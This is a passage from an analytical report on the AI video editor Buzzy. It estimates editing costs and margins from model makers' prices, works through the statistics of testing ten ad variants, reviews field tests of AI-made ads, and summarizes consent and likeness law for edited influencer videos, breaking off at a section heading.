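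Professional editing programs have also gained AI features, but most of these don't do what Buzzy does. *Video editing goes to AI with Resolve, Premiere* (Stark, 2026) describes the September updates to Blackmagic's DaVinci Resolve and to Adobe's Premiere and After Effects. In Resolve, an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can organize a project, remove unwanted clips or cut a long video down to its highlights. In Premiere, an editor can select a gap in the timeline and describe a shot to fill it. The After Effects assistant can rename clips, add markers and create motion effects from a prompt.

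The more direct threat came from Runway, which released a plugin for Premiere and After Effects on 8 September and one for Resolve on 23 September. The Adobe plugin lets an editor restyle a clip with Aleph 2.0 without taking it off the timeline. Someone who already works in Premiere now has little reason to export a clip, upload it to Buzzy and bring it back. The plugin doesn't help a shop owner who has never used Premiere, so the two companies are competing mostly for the filmmakers and studios that Creati began pursuing in July.

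In October, Runway introduced an advertising product for marketers that analyzes a company's best advertisements on Meta, Google and TikTok, makes variants and publishes the ones the customer approves. Buzzy's first version offered something similar.

Other developers are working on speed. Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2* describes a model that can change clothes or place products in a live stream at 1080p and 30 frames a second. *JoyAI Video Edit* (2026) describes an editor, released in August 2026, that anyone can download and that handles live or uploaded video at 720p and the same frame rate. It changes objects and backgrounds on request and accepts reference pictures, so a startup could build a chat-based editor on it without training a model or paying a rival for each edit.

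## What does an edit cost, and who keeps the money?

A Buzzy credit costs about one cent, but there seems to be no published figure for how many credits an edit uses. The cost of an edit therefore has to be estimated from what the makers of the base models charge. Filmora listed these monthly plans in June 2026:

| Plan | Price | Credits | Price per credit | Videos at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
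| Basic | $19 | 2,000 | 0.950 cents | 2 |
| Pro | $39 | 4,000 | 0.975 cents | 4 |
| Ultra | $99 | 10,000 | 0.990 cents | 6 |
| Infinite | $199 | 20,000 | 0.995 cents | 8 |

A credit costs slightly more on the larger plans, and the extra money mainly buys the ability to run more jobs at once.

Customers can upload human faces only on the Pro plan and above. Creati's main example for businesses is an influencer's video, so a shop owner who wants to make something similar may need the $39 plan. But Filmora mentions face uploads in connection with generating new clips, so the Basic plan may still accept footage of people for editing.

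These prices may be out of date. In her July post on Product Hunt, Zhang advertised a 60% discount on yearly subscriptions. If the discount applied to the June prices and the number of credits stayed the same, a credit would cost about 0.4 cents.

New users get 50 free credits, worth about 50 cents. Filmora complained that Buzzy doesn't always show users how many credits a job will take before they start it. Other application companies are more open about this. invideo's *AI Video Generation Credits & Usage* lists a price for each model and promises to show the exact cost before the customer confirms. On Magnific's *AI Video Generator* price list, editing one second of video takes 150 credits with one version of Decart's Lucy Edit and 1,500 with another. If Buzzy also charges by model, no single figure would cover all its edits.

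### What the model makers charge

An application company usually pays per job to use a base model through an API, a connection that lets its software send jobs to the model. ByteDance bills Seedance in tokens, which here are units of video size and length. According to Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, it counts the seconds of both the uploaded clip and the result when billing for an edit. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* gives the example of a 4-second clip based on 20 seconds of reference video, which costs as much as 24 seconds.

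ByteDance partly makes up for this with a lower rate per token. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing* quotes the list prices of BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud business, as $10.70 per million tokens without video input and $6.40 with it. Its example of a five-second clip at 720p, for $1.156, implies about 21,600 tokens a second. Editing a five-second clip then costs

(5 + 5) × 21,600 × $6.40 / 1,000,000 = $1.38

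That is 20% more than generating the clip. The same calculation works for Seedance 2.0, using the Chinese prices in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). The Kling and Runway rates come from CostBench's *All Kling API Plans & Pricing* and Runway's *API Pricing & Costs*. The table gives list prices per second of finished video, at 720p where the price depends on resolution.

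| Maker and model | Generating | Editing | Editing relative to generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 | $0.14 | $0.17 | 1.2 times |
| ByteDance, Seedance 2.5 | $0.23 | $0.28 | 1.2 times |
| Kuaishou, Kling 3.0, without sound | $0.084 | $0.126 | 1.5 times |
| Runway, Gen-4.5 and Aleph 2.0 | $0.12 | $0.28 | 2.3 times |

If Creati pays these list prices, a ten-second edit costs it between $1.26 and $2.80. A $19 subscription would cover the cost of about 7 to 15 such edits, so Creati would have to offer fewer to make a profit.

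### When is repair cheaper than another try?

Suppose that generating a clip costs *g* and that 5% of clips are usable, the rate implied by Zhang's remark about throwing away 95%. A user who keeps regenerating pays for 20 clips on average to get one, or 20*g*. Now suppose that an edit costs 2*g* and works half the time. One clip and two attempts at repairing it cost

*g* + 2 × 2*g* = 5*g*

At Seedance 2.5's list prices, regenerating five-second clips costs $23.12 and repairing them costs $3.92. The ratio between these costs is higher than 20 to 5 because Seedance edits cost less than 2*g*.

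By the time the user has to choose, the first clip is already paid for. The choice is then between the expected cost of a good repair and the expected cost of a good new clip. If *e* is the price of an edit, *q* the chance that it works, and *p* the share of new clips that are usable, repair is cheaper when

*e* / *q* < *g* / *p*

In the example, that is 4*g* against 20*g*. The two costs are equal when 25% of new clips are usable, and regenerating is cheaper when more are. The table shows the break-even share at the makers' actual prices.

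| Editing price relative to generating | If half of edits work | If one edit in five works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (Seedance) | 42% | 17% |
| 1.5 times (Kling) | 33% | 13% |
| 2.3 times (Runway) | 21% | 9% |

In ByteDance's own tests, at most 51% of Seedance 2.0 clips and 21% of Kling 3.0 clips were satisfactory on every visual measure. If half of the edits work, a Kling user who needs clips that good would usually do better to edit a flawed clip than to generate a new one. For a Seedance user with the same standard, either choice could be better. Seedance 2.0 produced usable footage at least 79% of the time, so someone who needs only that would do better to run the prompt again.

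A success rate of one half may be optimistic. The best open editor in *CoVEBench* got 52% of object replacements completely right, but that figure doesn't account for damage to the rest of the picture. If an edit at 2*g* works only one time in ten, a good repair costs 20*g* on average, which saves no money even on Zhang's figures.

The example also assumes that every rejected clip can be repaired, but editing is still much cheaper without that assumption. Suppose an edit can fix only one rejected clip in five. A user who throws the others away has to generate about four clips to get one that is usable or repairable, and usually has to repair it. The total cost is about 7*g*, compared with 20*g*.

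The cost also depends on the clip's length. To fix a four-second fault in a 15-second clip, the user can cut out those seconds, edit them and put them back. At Seedance 2.5's rates, each attempt costs about $1.11, compared with $3.47 for a new 15-second clip. The joins may show, and the user needs a second program to cut the clip, since Filmora found no trimming tool in Buzzy.

The model's price hardly matters for filmed footage, where the alternative is another shoot. One attempt at editing a 30-second advertisement costs about $8.30 at Seedance 2.5's rates, so ten attempts cost about $83.

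### How much is left for Creati?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. Creati hasn't published its gross margin, but two other companies that resell Seedance give an idea of what margin is possible in this market.

Runway charges $0.30 to generate a second of 720p video with Seedance 2.5, according to CostBench's *All Runway API Plans & Pricing*. If it pays BytePlus's list price of $0.23, it keeps 23% of that revenue. Runway adds $0.15 per second of uploaded video for an edit, which would raise its margin to 39%. Higgsfield charged $0.30 a second for Seedance 2.0, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Its margin would be 53% at the Chinese list price of $0.14.

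An estimate for Buzzy from these figures depends on several assumptions:

- Creati sends every job to a base model and pays the maker's list price.
- It sets its credit charges so that monthly customers pay a markup somewhere between Runway's 23% margin and Higgsfield's 53%.
- Monthly customers pay the June prices, and yearly customers get the same credits for 60% less.
- Creati has no other direct costs. In practice it also pays for card processing, storage, free credits and any language model that reads the requests.

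| Customer | Margin at Runway's level | Margin at Higgsfield's level |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly plan, all credits used | 23% | 53% |
| Monthly plan, 80% of credits used | 38% | 63% |
| Yearly plan, all credits used | −93% | −17% |
| Yearly plan, half of credits used | 4% | 42% |

On these assumptions, if a customer uses all the credits in a $39 Pro plan, Creati pays the model makers $18 to $30 and keeps $9 to $21. Creati makes money on the yearly plan only if many customers leave credits unused, or if it pays the model makers much less than the list price.

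Creati might pay less than list price for the models it uses. On AWS Marketplace, BytePlus sells *Dreamina Seedance 2.0* through private contracts and agrees on the price with each buyer. Kuaishou offers API customers a published 10% discount on prepaid packages of $3,780 and up. Creati could also run an open model on rented computers for simple edits. Its real margin could therefore be higher than any figure in the table.

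Creati suggests making ten versions of one advertisement. Under the same assumptions, if the advertisement is ten seconds long and each version takes two attempts, the models would cost roughly $25 to $56, and a monthly customer would pay roughly $33 to $120 in credits. That is cheap compared with filming ten advertisements, but probably too much for the Basic plan.

### Depending on suppliers that also compete

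Creati has offered more than 70 models since July, so it can replace a supplier more easily than in June, when Filmora named only Seedance, Kling and GPT Image 2.0. But the list doesn't show how customers' jobs are divided among the models. A later Product Hunt post promoted ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on Buzzy, so ByteDance is probably still a very important supplier.

Model prices can rise quickly. APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to the models, puts the token rate for Seedance 2.5 at about 1.5 times that of Seedance 2.0. If resellers moved customers to the new model without charging them more, a 53% margin would fall to 30%, and a reseller with a 23% margin would lose money.

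Competition between model makers limits this risk. In late August, CometAPI offered Wan 3.0 at $0.10 per second of 720p video, less than half its price for Seedance 2.5. But a cheaper model helps only if customers accept its results, and a business that has approved the look of one model's edits may not want to switch models halfway through a campaign.

#### Access

ByteDance announced prices for Seedance 2.0 in early March but at first limited the API to itself and invited business customers (CnTechPost, *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0*, 2026). It opened the API to businesses in China and abroad on 14 April (CnTechPost, *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats*, 2026). Creati launched Buzzy as an editor 16 days later. Creati may have had earlier access through an invitation or a reseller, but the timing shows how much a small company's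 plans can depend on a supplier's decision.

ByteDance's content rules could hurt Buzzy more than losing Seedance entirely, which it could survive by switching models. ByteDance's own video app, CapCut, blocks uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. Buzzy sells face uploads as a feature of its more expensive plans. If ByteDance applied CapCut's rule to every API customer, and to video as well as images, Creati could no longer use Seedance for its influencer example.

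#### The disputes over Seedance

In February 2026, Disney and other Hollywood studios objected that ByteDance's tools could produce their characters and the likenesses of celebrities without permission. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, but the studios have not yet gone to court over Seedance.

On 17 August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards in Seedance and in ByteDance's image model, Seedream. *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report, mentions no payment and no promise by the studios not to sue. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*). Such documents usually set out intentions rather than binding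 duties. *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that the parties still had to settle the scope of any licences, who would monitor compliance, and how to resolve disputes.

ByteDance said its newer models already had stronger protections. Stricter filters could reject more uploads from Buzzy's customers, for example when a film poster hangs behind the presenter. They would also lower the risk that a finished advertisement contains a character someone else owns.

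A separate lawsuit accuses ByteDance of wrongly copying YouTube videos to train video models, and in October a court allowed it to proceed, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). MediaPost gives MagicVideo, another ByteDance model, as an example. The court has not decided whether ByteDance broke the law. If ByteDance trained Seedance on videos collected in the same way, a loss could affect that model too, and application companies would then face higher prices or another change of model.

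#### Selling to the same customers

The model makers also sell directly to Creati's customers. ByteDance offers its models through TikTok, CapCut and its creative site Dreamina. In June, Kuaishou extended Kling's editing to clips of 3 to 15 seconds and to 4K, according to Atlas Cloud's *Kling 3.0 Turbo and Omni* (2026). 4K is well above the 1080p limit that Filmora reported for Buzzy that month.

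A model maker can also charge its own subscribers less than it charges application companies. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026) lists 100 credits at $1.33 on the smallest paid plan and $0.62 on the largest. The largest plan renews at $159.99 a month and is supposed to cover 1,300 videos at 720p, or about 12 cents each. Even a three-second clip, the shortest Kling 3.0 makes, has a list price of 25 cents through the API. The comparison is rough because Kling doesn't specify the length or model behind its count of 1,300. But if it is close, Creati can't match Kling's price for heavy users without losing money.

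In reviews collected by CostBench, Kling subscribers also complain of paying for failed clips, losing unused credits and struggling to cancel. Creati could win some of them over with clearer prices and fair refunds, but it hides the cost of some Buzzy jobs.

### Zhang's answer

Zhang expects base models to solve generation. She argues that application companies should therefore work on finding ideas before generation and changing the output afterward. She says they should eventually charge a commission on the results their videos achieve.

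The first part of this argument is sensible. A company with $20 million can't outspend ByteDance on training, and every improvement in a base model makes a product that only generates clips less distinctive. But editing offers little protection from this, because model makers sell editing tools too. Other application companies can also rent those tools, just as they rent generators. For example, invideo's list includes Runway's Aleph 2.0, Grok Imagine Video Edit and FLUX 3 Video Edit.

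Finding ideas is no safer for Creati, because Runway's new advertising product competes there too. Creati could still help customers by choosing the right model for each edit, checking that the label is correct, and redoing the edit at its own expense when it isn't. A company that makes its own model has less reason to recommend a rival's, though Runway already sells Seedance and Adobe sells Aleph.

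A commission would change Creati's business more. Its income would depend on what a video earned for the customer, so a fall in the price of editing would raise its margin instead of forcing it to cut prices. Creati would also take on the risk that subscribers carry today, because it would earn nothing from an advertisement that failed. At Seedance 2.5's list price, making ten versions of a 30-second advertisement, with two attempts at each, would cost Creati about $166. With a commission of 5% on extra sales, the customer would have to sell about $3,300 more before Creati covered that cost.

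Creati and the shop would also have to agree on which sales came from the edit. A shop that sold $10,000 of a product one month with the original video and $12,000 the next month with the edited one might owe commission on the extra $2,000, or on less if the second month included a holiday. Creati would need access to the shop's sales records or the advertising platform's data.

ByteDance is better placed to charge this way. It owns TikTok, where it can see which videos people watch and which products they buy in the app, and it doesn't pay another company's markup on Seedance. Creati's best chance may be with businesses that advertise on several platforms and want someone independent of all of them to compare the results.

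## Can a marketer find the best of ten edited advertisements in minutes?

A marketer probably can't find the best of ten edited advertisements in minutes. Buzzy may be able to make the ten versions quickly, but learning which one sells best usually takes days or weeks, and more visitors than most small businesses get. In the April release, Creati promised to cut the search for the best-converting version from several days to "just a few minutes". A conversion is the action the advertiser wants a visitor to take, usually a purchase, and the conversion rate is the share of visitors who take it.

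The sentence makes more sense if Creati meant the time saved on filming. Even then, making ten versions may take more than a few minutes. In June, Buzzy's $39 plan ran four jobs at once, so ten would take three rounds, and someone has to check every label. Faster editing also doesn't shorten the wait for customers to buy.

The advertising platforms recommend much longer tests. TikTok's *Split Test Best Practices* tells advertisers to allow at least seven days. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation describes creative tests with two to five versions, so ten advertisements would not fit in one test.

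### How many visitors does a test need?

Suppose the original advertisement converts 2.0% of the people who click through to the shop, and an edited version converts 2.4%. That is a fifth more sales. To detect the difference, each version needs about this many visitors:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, which means that two equally good versions will look different in 5% of tests. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is

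(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0234) / 0.004² ≈ 21,100

With that many visitors, the original makes about 422 sales and the edited version about 506. Chance typically moves the gap between the two by about 30 sales, so a gap of 84 is fairly convincing. With a tenth of the visitors, the expected gap would be about 8 sales, and chance would typically move it by about 10.

Testing ten versions means comparing nine with the original, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. If all ten are equally good, nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one false alarm. In the two-sided test above, half of the false alarms make a version look worse, so the chance of a false winner is about 20%. If the marketer tests only for improvements, at the same 5% level, that chance is the full 37%. The real figures are somewhat lower because all nine comparisons share one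 original.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by nine. Each comparison then faces a stricter test, with z₁ at 2.77, so it needs more visitors.

| Improvement to detect | Two versions, each | Ten versions, each | Ten versions, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from 2.0% to 2.4% | 21,100 visitors | 35,100 visitors | 351,000 visitors |
| Conversion from 2.0% to 3.0% | 3,800 visitors | 6,400 visitors | 64,000 visitors |
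| Conversion from 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,140 visitors | 1,890 visitors | 18,900 visitors |
| Click-through from 1.0% to 1.2% | 42,700 impressions | 71,100 impressions | 711,000 impressions |

A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need almost a year for the first test and 19 days for the third. If each visitor cost 50 cents in advertising, the first test would cost about $175,000, while making ten short versions would cost perhaps $33 to $120 in credits.

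Counting clicks is much quicker. An impression is one showing of an advertisement, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. At a click-through rate of 1%, getting 351,000 visitors takes 35 million impressions, about 50 times as many as the click test in the last row needs. But the version with the most clicks may not sell the most, because something like a strange background can attract curious people who never buy.

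Real differences can also be much smaller than a fifth. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that makes video advertisements for TikTok. Training the system on viewers' responses raised conversion by 2.63% relative to the earlier version. Detecting a rise of that size from a 2% conversion rate would take about 1.1 million visitors per advertisement. The 2.63% is an average over many advertisements, so two individual ones could differ by more.

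A marketer who picks the version with the most sales after 1,000 visitors each may just be picking the luckiest one. If all ten convert at 2%, each should make about 20 sales, but the luckiest will typically make about 27. That is a third more than expected, and its conversion rate will most likely fall back to 2% afterward. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant gap also produces false winners. With ten evenly spaced checks, the false alarm rate for a single comparison rises from 5% to about 19%.

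### Giving better versions more visitors

Bandit methods reduce the cost of a test by sending more visitors to the better-performing versions as results come in. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler also has to choose between trying other machines and staying with the one that has paid best.

In one common method, the software keeps a range of plausible conversion rates for each version. For every new visitor, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the version with the highest drawn rate. It shows versions with poor sales less and less often, but a version with few visitors still has a chance of being shown because its range is wide.

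Dropping weak versions early helps most when some are clearly bad. If five of the ten convert at only 1%, about 3,900 visitors each would usually be enough to show this, and dropping those five would cut the full test from 351,000 visitors to about 195,000. It helps much less when all ten perform similarly, because telling a 2.0% conversion rate from 2.4% still takes a lot of sales.

Bandits can also reduce lost sales. If one version converts at 2.4% and the other nine at 2.0%, a test that splits 351,000 visitors evenly makes about 1,260 fewer sales than showing everyone the best version. A bandit can recover some of those sales, which may matter more to a shop than a precise estimate. But bandits need quick feedback. If customers take a week to decide, the software favours versions that appeal to impulse buyers during that week.

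According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), marketing researchers Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used a related method called active learning, in which the results so far determine what to test next. They applied it to AI-made background images in a live campaign for an outdoor-activities company.

### When the platform chooses the audience

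Even after a very large test, a marketer can pick the wrong version, because advertising platforms may show the two versions to different kinds of people. A platform first assigns users at random to version A or B. Its delivery algorithm then selects which users in each group see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it. Researchers call this difference in audiences divergent delivery.

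Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed this in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit. They ran 14 advertisements through Facebook's testing tool for three weeks and reached 96,150 people. The audience was 52.2% female for the domestic violence officer advertisements, which mostly showed women, and 47.4% female for advertisements with a male patrol officer in the foreground. The gap is small, but gender is one of the few traits Facebook reports to advertisers, and its algorithm uses many others that they can't see.

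An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. A shop tests two backgrounds, and the platform shows the high-tech one to more of the shop's regular customers:

| | Kitchen background | High-tech background |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers who buy | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| New customers who buy | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Regular customers' share of visitors | 40% | 70% |
| **Overall conversion rate** | **2.2%** | **2.8%** |

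The high-tech background sells 10% less well to both groups, yet its overall conversion rate is 27% higher. More visitors would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion that this background sells better.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the audiences for each version of an ad on 86 characteristics, across 181,890 A/B tests on Meta. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Some of these differences arose because advertisers gave the versions different budgets or target audiences. When the settings matched, the share was 14.4% for tests aimed at conversions and 5.1% for tests aimed at awareness. The share may be higher for conversions because the algorithm looks for likely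 buyers, who can differ from one version to the next.

Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because it shows an advertiser how each version would perform in normal use. I think that is right for a shop that will keep running the winner on Meta in the same way. But divergent delivery doesn't help a shop that wants to use the winner on its own website, or to know whether high-tech backgrounds sell bottles.

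Advertisers can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues recommend giving each advertisement the same budget, audience, schedule and placements, and telling the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of looking for buyers. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a campaign that also tried to limit each person to one impression and ran for several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area. A test like this is fairer but slower, because the platform stops looking for the people most likely to buy.

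Many advertisers' tests are already too small. The average conversion-focused test with matching settings had about 23,000 impressions, which would bring 230 visitors at a 1% click-through rate.

### Could software predict the winner?

The most realistic way to get an answer in minutes is to predict how the advertisements will perform before anyone sees them. Creati doesn't claim in its release that Buzzy does this, and ByteDance's results suggest that such predictions would not be very reliable.

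Bu and colleagues collected a million pairs of advertisements on TikTok, using a delivery system that bypassed the usual ranking and showed up to 12 videos for the same product at random. This largely avoids divergent delivery. Each pair contained the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates in such a group. A model trained on nearly all of these pairs picked the better video in 60.85% of the pairs held back for testing. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on human judgements of quality scored 53.3%.

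Some of the errors may come from the data. ByteDance accepted videos with as few as 1,000 impressions, which means about ten clicks at a 1% click-through rate, so luck could decide which video counted as better. Even so, the model had far more data than Creati is likely to have, and it only had to choose between two videos. A prediction like this could help a marketer choose which three of ten versions to test, but the marketer would still need to run the test.

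### Field tests of AI advertisements

Published field tests since 2025 have mostly compared clicks on AI-made and human-made still pictures. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures on the advertising network Taboola. Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested both AI-made and AI-edited pictures (NYU Stern, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, 2025). Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor tested something closer to edited footage (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, 2025). *CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested videos that software assembled from existing clips for the Chinese retailer JD.com.

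| Source | What viewers saw | Test | Result | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Videos of an AI double of a real presenter | Random assignment of 21,328 customers on WhatsApp | Click-through 6.5 points above a generic video and 9.4 above a personalized picture | Three business partners, no funder named |
| NYU Stern | AI-made or AI-edited pictures | Google display campaign, 105,999 impressions in ten groups | Up to 19% more clicks for AI-made pictures, no significant gain for edited ones | No funder named |
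| Exner and colleagues | AI-made pictures | 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers in 2023, compared within campaigns | No significant difference on average | Commissioned by Taboola |
| INFORMS | AI-made background pictures | Live Instagram campaign, sample size not given | Click-through of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a human designer | No funder named |
| Bu and colleagues | AI-made videos, some edited from existing material | Test on TikTok, sample size not given | 2.7% more clicks than the system's earlier version | ByteDance staff |
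| Huang and colleagues | Videos assembled from existing clips | One week, 430 products, over 10 million impressions | Click-through of 2.21%, the highest of the methods compared | JD.com staff |

The sample size for the NYU and Emory study comes from *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, which sells AI-made advertisements. AdNews reported in *Study* (2026) that Taboola commissioned the research on its network.

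#### Edited pictures and footage

The NYU and Emory result is a bad sign for Buzzy. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the edits changed backgrounds or faces, and viewers found the edited pictures less realistic. The researchers think an existing design leaves AI too little freedom to improve the picture. Fully AI-made advertisements did best when AI also redesigned the product's packaging, but a shop with stock to sell has to show the packaging it already has.

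However, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain. If the ten groups had equal shares of the impressions, comparing two of them would miss a real 10% improvement about 70% of the time. A gain of that size would be valuable to a shop.

Choosing edits based on past results may also work better. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) pairs pictures of the same product with low and high click-through rates, and trains a model to suggest changes to the weaker one. It reports higher click-through rates for the edited pictures it shows as examples. These examples suggest that the choice of edit matters, but they don't show the average effect.

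Kumar and Kapoor's video experiment resembles Creati's request to change a presenter's script. They used AI and 10 to 15 minutes of footage of an Indian retailer's brand ambassador to make a digital double speak a message based on each customer's purchases. But the comparison video was generic, so the gain may have come from the personal message rather than the AI. Each customer also saw only one message, and the novelty may wear off.

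The ByteDance and JD.com tests include a different kind of editing. ByteDance's software might change the music, add a call to buy or combine clips, and JD.com's puts clips in order. Huang and colleagues removed clips with people on camera, so their result provides very little evidence about influencers.

There appears to be no published field test of Creati's main example, in which AI replaces the product in an influencer's video. Little evidence exists on how AI advertisements in general affect sales. Exner and colleagues found no significant effect on purchases among people who clicked.

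#### When viewers notice the AI

Viewers respond less well when they think an advertisement was made with AI. Exner and colleagues asked people to judge whether pictures looked AI-made. AI pictures that looked human-made got more clicks than human-made ones, but those that looked artificial did not. People also rated about a quarter of the human-made pictures as likely or definitely AI, so a badly blended bottle in a filmed advertisement could make viewers suspect the genuine parts too.

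Labels had a larger effect in the NYU and Emory study. Advertisements labelled as AI-made or AI-edited had a click-through rate of 2.56%, which was 31.5% lower than the 3.73% for unlabelled human-made ones. This difference matters wherever the law or a platform requires a label. The labels were on still pictures, and viewers may mind less when AI has changed only one object in a real video.

A survey in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Participants preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones 59.1% of the time, but that preference fell by 21.2 percentage points when they correctly recognized which advertisement was AI-made. The survey measured stated preferences, not clicks or purchases.

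### Creati's claims about its customers

In 2025, before Buzzy existed, AIM Research reported that some customers of Creati's earlier video tool saw conversion rates rise from 5% to 50%. It also reported that mixing AI with human influencer content raised click-through rates by up to 20% for some campaigns.

The 20% figure is believable because it is close to the NYU and Emory result for fully AI-made pictures. But "up to" and "some" mean that it describes the best cases. Suppose 100 campaigns each compare two versions, with 10,000 impressions per version, and AI has no effect on the 1% click-through rate. About ten would still show a rise of 20% or more by chance.

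The tenfold rise from 5% to 50% is much harder to believe as an effect of the video alone. In the Instagram test, the AI pictures had about one and a half times the human designer's click-through rate, and clicks are usually easier to increase than sales. A shop where half the visitors buy something would be extraordinary. The number could still be true if a conversion meant something easier, such as opening a product page, or if the later video went mainly to loyal customers.

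AIM Research doesn't give enough detail to judge either claim. It doesn't say how many customers Creati looked at, how many visitors each had, what counted as a conversion or how long the measurement lasted. It also doesn't say whether the old and new advertisements ran at the same time, to similar people and at the same product price.

Creati could test the larger claim, that a video raised conversion from 5% to 50%, by showing the old and new versions to separate groups of about 20 randomly chosen visitors. That would usually be enough to detect an increase that large, so a busy shop could find the better of two such versions in a few minutes.

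## What permission and disclosure does an edited video of a person need?

A business that uses Buzzy to edit a new product into an influencer's hands will usually need her permission. The video must also accurately represent her experience of the product, and in the European Union it probably needs a visible label. These requirements are separate, so a false endorsement isn't allowed even if she agreed to the video and it is labeled.

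Creati proposed replacing product A with product B in an influencer's video in the April release, as well as changing a presenter's script. It didn't mention asking the influencer, paying her for the new advertisement or telling viewers about the edit.

### What the contract allows

An influencer who films her own video normally owns the copyright, so the shop needs her permission to make altered versions as well as to run the original. Her contract may also limit the shop to certain platforms, a few months or one named product. If the contract lets the shop "edit" the video, she could fairly argue that she agreed to cuts and captions, not to an advertisement for another product. She may also have promised another company not to promote products like B.

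A California law in force since January 2025 makes some contract clauses on digital replicas unenforceable. It applies to a clause that lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. Creati's argument for the product swap is that it saves a reshoot, which is work the influencer would have done in person.

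California's definition of a replica includes an edited recording of a real performance only if the edit materially alters the performance's "fundamental character", so the shop could argue that its video doesn't qualify. Giving her new words would very likely be a material alteration. A product swap is a harder case because her face, voice and gestures may all stay the same. But the point of her performance was to recommend product A, so she has a good argument that replacing it changes the performance's character.

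A clear contract would specify the products or product range the shop may swap in and whether it may change her words, and would let her reject the result. It would probably also set a fee. At Seedance 2.5's list price, one attempt at editing a 30-second advertisement costs about $8. If the original shoot cost $5,000, the shop could pay her $1,000 for each new product and still save nearly $4,000. Her fee would then be the main cost of the new advertisement.

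### Her face and voice

US states give people some control over the commercial use of their identity, even without a contract. This is called the right of publicity. New York requires written consent before a business uses a living person's picture or voice in advertising. California also requires consent, and a business that knowingly fails to get it owes the person $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus its profits from the use. Both laws apply whether or not the business used AI. Consent to appear in an advertisement for one product probably doesn't cover an advertisement for another unless it is worded broadly.

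In *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the law firm Croke Fairchild advises advertisers to check for consent whenever they replicate or enhance a real person's likeness, separately from any decision about labels, because "a disclosure does not cure a consent problem."

Cropping the video to show only her hands would weaken a likeness claim, since viewers might no longer recognize her. The shop would still need permission to alter footage she owns, and it would lose the familiar face it paid for.

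Changing the script usually means imitating her voice as well. AIM Research reported in 2025 that Creati had worked with more than 20 influencers to clone their vocal styles for its synthetic presenters, but the article doesn't describe the terms. An influencer who helps build a voice library knows that software will speak in her voice, but one who filmed a single shoppable video may not.

#### A possible federal rule

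The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone in the country a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Like California's law, the bill as introduced in May covers real performances whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. A licence from a living adult would have to be written and signed, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. A licence from someone under 18 could last no more than five years and would need court approval.

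The shop would be liable only if it knew it lacked authorization or deliberately avoided finding out. Not knowing would be a weak defence for an owner who personally asked Buzzy for the swap and never contacted the influencer.

Creati would have more protection. The bill targets tools designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, tools with little other commercial use, and tools marketed for making such replicas. Buzzy has plenty of other uses, such as changing a background. Creati would risk more if it advertised Buzzy as a way to use named influencers' likenesses without asking them.

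The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). On 24 June, the committee sent the full Senate an amended version that replaced the introduced text, so these details may have changed. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since, and shops still have to comply with each state's law.

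### An endorsement she never gave

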